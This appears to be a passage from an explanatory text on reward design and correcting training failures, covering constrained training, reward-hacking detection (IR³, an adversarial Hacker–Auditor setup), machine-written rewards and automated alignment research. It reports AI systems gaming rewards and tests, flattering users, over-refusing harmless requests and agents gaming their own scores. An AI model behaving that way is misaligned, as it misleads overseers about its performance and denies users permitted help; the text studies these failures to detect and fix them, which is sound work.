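More data and larger models can help too. Li and colleagues found that many training photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, carry a watermark in Chinese. Adding a similar watermark to test images of every kind reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older model, by 26.7 points. Some much larger models trained on more data lost only 3 or 4 points, but none avoided the drop entirely. One reason may be that the larger collections also contain watermarked photographs of cartons, so they repeat the misleading clue.

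These improvements are possible because one rule could serve everyone. A bird's shape identifies it against any background. Similarly, in a small experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of simulated users wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a short, cheerful review satisfies both groups.

More data or computing power won't help if groups want incompatible things from a single answer. Suppose 80% of users want answer A, 20% want answer B, and the chatbot can't tell them apart. Always giving A satisfies the 80% and none of the others. Under maximin, the chatbot would choose between A and B at random, which satisfies half of each group but lowers the overall share of satisfied users from 80% to 50%. If the chatbot knows which group a user belongs to, as in Ramesh and colleagues' method, it can give each user the answer they want.

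Knowing the user doesn't help with the shared-budget problem, where groups compete for a fixed supply, as ARMMAN's mothers do for phone calls from health workers. Worst-group training can change who gets the calls, but only more health workers would remove the trade-off.

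## What can replace or check hand-set weights?

Worst-group training adjusts its weights automatically, but only in response to differences between groups. Designers can use a similar method to keep any measurable harm below a limit. The delivery robot's designer would decide how many collisions a month are acceptable, and the training program would adjust the collision penalty to meet that limit.

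### Setting a limit instead of a weight

In constrained training, the robot maximises deliveries subject to a limit on collisions. A common method subtracts λ for each collision, as an ordinary penalty would, but changes λ, the multiplier, after every round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{collisions} - \text{limit})\}$$

Here α controls the size of each change. With a limit of two collisions a month, an α of 0.5 and a multiplier that starts at 1, three updates might look like this:

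| Update | Collisions a month | Change in the multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

The multiplier rises while the robot's collisions exceed the limit and falls while they are below it. Sharma and Meshram's running deficit follows the same rule, but with a target for charged cars instead of a limit on collisions.

People can discuss a limit more easily than a weight. A town council could have a view on whether two collisions a month is too many, but probably not on whether the penalty should be 3 or 3.5. The final multiplier also shows the approximate tradeoff, so if it settles at 3, lowering the limit by one collision a month would mean roughly three fewer deliveries.

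A limit can still be badly chosen. At the delivery robot's minimum risk of 3% per trip, about 67 trips a month cause two collisions on average. The program would keep raising the multiplier until most trips were no longer worth making.

The multiplier also has the same problem as other weighted sums. Of the delivery robot's three policies, the fast one scored 10 for speed and 2 for safety, the moderate one 6.5 and 4, and the cautious one 4 and 7. If the designer requires a safety score of at least 4, the multiplier on safety rises to 1.2, where the fast and cautious policies tie, and then stays near that value, so the robot switches between the two. Using the fast policy on 60% of trips gives an average safety score of exactly 4, which meets the limit even though most trips score 2. The robot would settle on the moderate policy only if the designer applied the limit to every trip instead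 of to the average.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied a limit of this kind to language models that had already learned to hack a reward model. To measure the hacking, they trained a new reward network to pick out the trained model's answer from among several by the original model, so that the network's scores captured what training had changed. They then broke each score down into contributions from many features and looked for features that contributed unusually much in a small set of known hacked answers.

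For example, helpfulness might usually add 2.0 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and add 2.3 in the hacked answers. Padding might usually add 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and add 1.1 in the hacked answers. The method flags anything more than 2 standard deviations above its usual level, so it flags padding, which is 3 above, but not helpfulness, which is only 0.6 above even though it adds more to the score.

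One of their four repairs maximises the unflagged part of the reward, using a multiplier to keep the flagged part within a limit, typically 10–20% of its original level. They tested the repairs on long-windedness, excessive refusals and an artificial case of over-optimisation. They report that the repairs consistently reduced hacking and kept capabilities within 3% of the original model's.

Beigi and colleagues also say that the multiplier guarantees the limit will hold once training converges. The guarantee applies to the average of what they measured, so individual answers can exceed the limit, and it covers only the flagged features. If none of the known hacked answers flattered the user, any reward for flattery would stay in the part that training maximises. Similarly, a limit on the delivery robot's collisions would not stop it from throwing parcels over the fence.

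### Rewards written by language models

Designers can also have a language model write the reward terms and set their weights. Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues published in 2023, does this for simulated robots. As Lee and colleagues describe it, a language model takes the task and the simulator's code and writes several reward functions. A program trains a robot on each function and keeps the best function. The language model then receives statistics for each reward term, such as its average and maximum, and writes improved versions.

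On standard tasks, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts. In the package task that Lee and colleagues used, the instruction was to stay in contact with the package and push it. Eureka's humanoid moved the package to the target in 95% of attempts, but sometimes by throwing it. Throwing a package can produce much the same statistics as pushing it gently.

Their own system, the Reward Design Agent, adds video. GPT-5 splits the instruction into steps, watches recordings of the trained robot, scores each step and rewrites the reward. In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package instead of using its hands. GPT-5 changed the reward so that moving the package counted only to the extent that both hands were touching it. Verma's correctness gate similarly made a search agent's bonuses depend on a right answer. The robot already delivered the package every time when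 it scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. Over five rounds, that score rose to about 0.67, compared with 0.29 for Eureka.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid. The simulator measured success, and another model, GPT-4.1, evaluated videos for how well each robot followed its instruction.

| Source of the reward | Arm: followed instruction | Arm: succeeded | Humanoid: followed instruction | Humanoid: succeeded |
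|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | **0.95** | **0.90** | **0.70** | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | **0.52** |
| Human experts, many terms | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The human experts' results on the humanoid tasks are 0.25 and 0.08 in the paper's text, but the results for the individual tasks average to the lower figures in the table.

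The judge's scores call for some caution. In the basketball task, GPT-4.1 gave the Reward Design Agent's robot a perfect 1.00 for following the instruction, even though the robot never succeeded. Without basketball, the average scores on the humanoid tasks fall to 0.60 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.46 for Eureka, so the lead shrinks but doesn't disappear. Lee and colleagues also say they divided the judge's 1-to-5 marks by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but several of their scores are lower.

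The basketball task also shows that machine-written rewards can have the same faults as hand-written ones. The reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it, much as the grasping reward had kept Popov and colleagues' arm from letting go of its brick. Searching for a reward for a humanoid task also takes 240 to 360 hours on a graphics processor, because the program has to train a robot on every candidate reward.

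Wang and colleagues examined what goes wrong when a language model writes a reward in a single attempt. In DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Other rewards used the wrong numbers for the agent's actions, or relied on information that the simulator didn't provide. A few were too small to guide the agent.

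The language model then revised its reward function after short test runs. A program measured success and reward, and warned the model if, for example, the agent earned high reward but rarely finished the task. The table gives success rates.

| Task | No added reward | One attempt | After revision | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, larger version | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | **100%** |
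| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | **86.7%** | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | **64.4%** | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | **27.2%** | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last two tasks, the agent did best with no added reward. The gains in the first two seem to come less from the diagnosis than from a standard list of common mistakes in the revision prompt. With the list and the raw results but no specific warnings, success was still 87.6% in DoorKey and 70.7% in KeyCorridor, compared with 68.6% and 11.5% with the raw results alone. Wang and colleagues also gave the one-attempt method the same list and a full description of the simulator. Revision then showed no clear benefit over it in any of six comparisons, after they corrected for the number of tests.

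The warning about reward hacking sometimes lowered performance. In a small test with three runs per setting, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched the warning off. The warning had probably raised false alarms, which led the language model to change rewards that were already working.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can also treat its reward function as a clue to what the designer wants, instead of as a complete statement of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They assume that a designer writes a reward with a particular test environment in mind, and is more likely to write one that produces good behaviour there. The agent works backwards from the written reward to the true rewards that would explain it:

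$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{written}) \;\propto\; e^{\beta V(\text{written},\,\text{true})}\,P(\text{true}) \,/\, Z(\text{true})$$

*V* is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environment, and β measures how reliably the designer picks good rewards. *Z* is the sum of the exponential terms for every reward the designer could have written, so that the probabilities of those rewards add up to 1.

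Say the delivery robot's designer tests it in a town where it can follow a path or cut across a lawn. The path is worth 8. The lawn is worth 10 if damage to grass doesn't matter and 4 if it does. The designer can include a penalty for grass, which sends the robot along the path, or omit it, which sends the robot across the lawn. With β at 0.5, a designer who cares about grass would include the penalty 88% of the time, and one who doesn't would include it 27% of the time. If both kinds of designer started out equally likely, seeing the penalty raises the probability that grass matters from 50% to 77%.

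The town had no ice, so a penalty for ice would have changed nothing there. A designer who thinks ice is dangerous is therefore as likely to leave out the penalty as one who thinks ice is harmless, so its absence leaves the robot as uncertain about ice as before. An ordinary robot would treat the missing penalty as a weight of zero and drive across a frozen pond to save time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the inference with cautious planning, in which the agent prefers plans that do well even under the worst of the plausible true rewards. The agent needs this caution because maximising the average reward can still favour a dangerous plan. Suppose crossing the pond is worth 10 when the ice holds and −20 when it breaks, and the robot puts the chance of breaking at 5%. Crossing is then worth 8.5 on average, so a robot that maximised the average would choose it over a path worth 8.

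The same caution can make a robot avoid harmless things, such as a new kind of paving. The experiments used small grid worlds. The inference takes a lot of computation when there are many possible rewards, because the agent has to work out what behaviour each would have produced. The agent also has to recognise that ice is new. If its sensors register ice as wet pavement, it has no reason to be uncertain.

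### Searching for exploits during training

A designer can catch some faults before training by adding up the reward for a few imagined outcomes, as Knox and colleagues did when they compared a crash with staying parked. This check finds only the failures somebody thinks of. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one model to look for other failures.

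Their "Hacker" is a language model that tries to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught by a second model, the "Auditor". The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability, *A*, that an answer is genuinely good. As the Hacker finds new tricks, the Auditor trains on them. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it to train a fresh chatbot on

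$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where *R* is the reward model's score and γ sets how severe the gate is. On 1,000 high-scoring answers, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, an answer at the first level keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps about 4%. This assumes positive scores. If *R* were −2, multiplying it by a small number would raise the reward of a suspicious answer.

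The results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models tested, were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | **36.4%** |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | **79.2** | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length of answers (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | **157** |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | **18.4%** |
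| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | **38.4%** |

The Auditor removed most of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. It worked less well on code, where nearly a fifth of programs still gamed the tests.

Beigi and colleagues also tested the Auditor on problems it had not been trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy shortened the chatbot's answers from 347 tokens to 178 and reduced test-gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. One trained only on length reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. In these tests, correcting one failure reduced others, whereas Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a model less accurate and more confident. A likely reason is that the Auditor checks for a general sign of exploitation, while a length penalty acts only on length.

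The method requires access to the reward model's internal activity, which outside researchers often don't have. It also uses the original human judgements as its standard for a good answer, so if the annotators preferred flattery, the Auditor would classify a flattering answer as genuine.

### Testing behaviours that the correction did not target

In regression testing, software developers rerun old tests after every change to see whether it has broken anything. Chatbot developers can do the same after a correction, but only for behaviours they have a test for. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o.

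Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm, and tests can still miss rare problems. If a designer checks 20 behaviours that the correction hasn't affected, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. This assumes the tests are independent. A habit that appears in one answer in 1,000 will be absent from a test of 500 answers about 61% of the time.

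Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide the largest test so far of targeted corrections combined with checks of this kind. They had AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to correct ten faults in small open models:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- helping with harmful requests disguised to get past safety training (jailbreaks), and obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool results (prompt injection)
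- power seeking, reward hacking, social bias and privacy violations

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

The score for each fault combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the correction had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, though its ordinary average would be 53%. The geometric mean works like selection by product in the ARMMAN simulations.

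Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the original model in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

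Most of these corrections used new training examples or comparisons between answers rather than changing the weights of a reward function. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. For power seeking, 95% made preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The results are strong evidence that targeted corrections can work, but only indirect evidence about changing reward terms.

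The best correction for deception shows how to guard against a side effect in advance. The model tended to go along with false statements in its prompt, but training it to ignore them could also have taught it to ignore legitimate instructions or contradict everything. The agent therefore wrote pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one.

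### Whether the corrections harmed anything else

Chen and colleagues tested every method on general knowledge, school mathematics and following formatting instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for its score on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. That rule allows small losses. On a 400-question test, a model that scores 60% has an interval of about 5 points either way, so a drop of several points could pass.

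The jailbreak experiments also included a check for whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Without it, the agents would have replaced a model that was too willing to help with one that refused nearly everything. When agents worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench, the methods that failed the check closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst cases across these experiments, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

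Using only one benchmark also produced corrections that didn't generalise. One team closed 70.9% of the gap on the single prompt injection test it worked on. On two other tests of the same fault, its best method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

In the experiments that corrected each of the ten faults separately, the rules for accepting a method did not cover the other nine, so a method that reduced sycophancy could have passed even if it increased deception. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that correcting one fault can worsen another, and in later experiments their agents worked on all ten together. In one of these experiments, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten faults, made the model refuse more harmless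 requests or made it more aware that it was being tested.

After about 60 hours, the best method had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The method used only about 2,400 examples. This is encouraging because it suggests that a single correction can improve many behaviours without an obvious trade-off among them. But the 65% was measured with Petri, and the agents were trying to raise their Petri score, so Petri was not an independent test as it had been in the earlier experiments.

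Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour, either. On Petri's deception measure, where lower is better, the original model scored 7.5. The winning method scored 5.7, no better than the 5.4 of a mid-ranked method with a much lower benchmark score. The study made this comparison for only two faults, so it is hard to say how general the pattern is.

A monitor found the agents gaming their own score in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier result. None of these attempts became a reported method. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper, argues that optimisation will concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Public benchmarks reduce that risk only for faults that people already know how to measure.

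Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the results better. Anthropic says that the accepted methods may have damaged important capabilities that nobody measured, and that the researchers did not test whether the improvements persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks.
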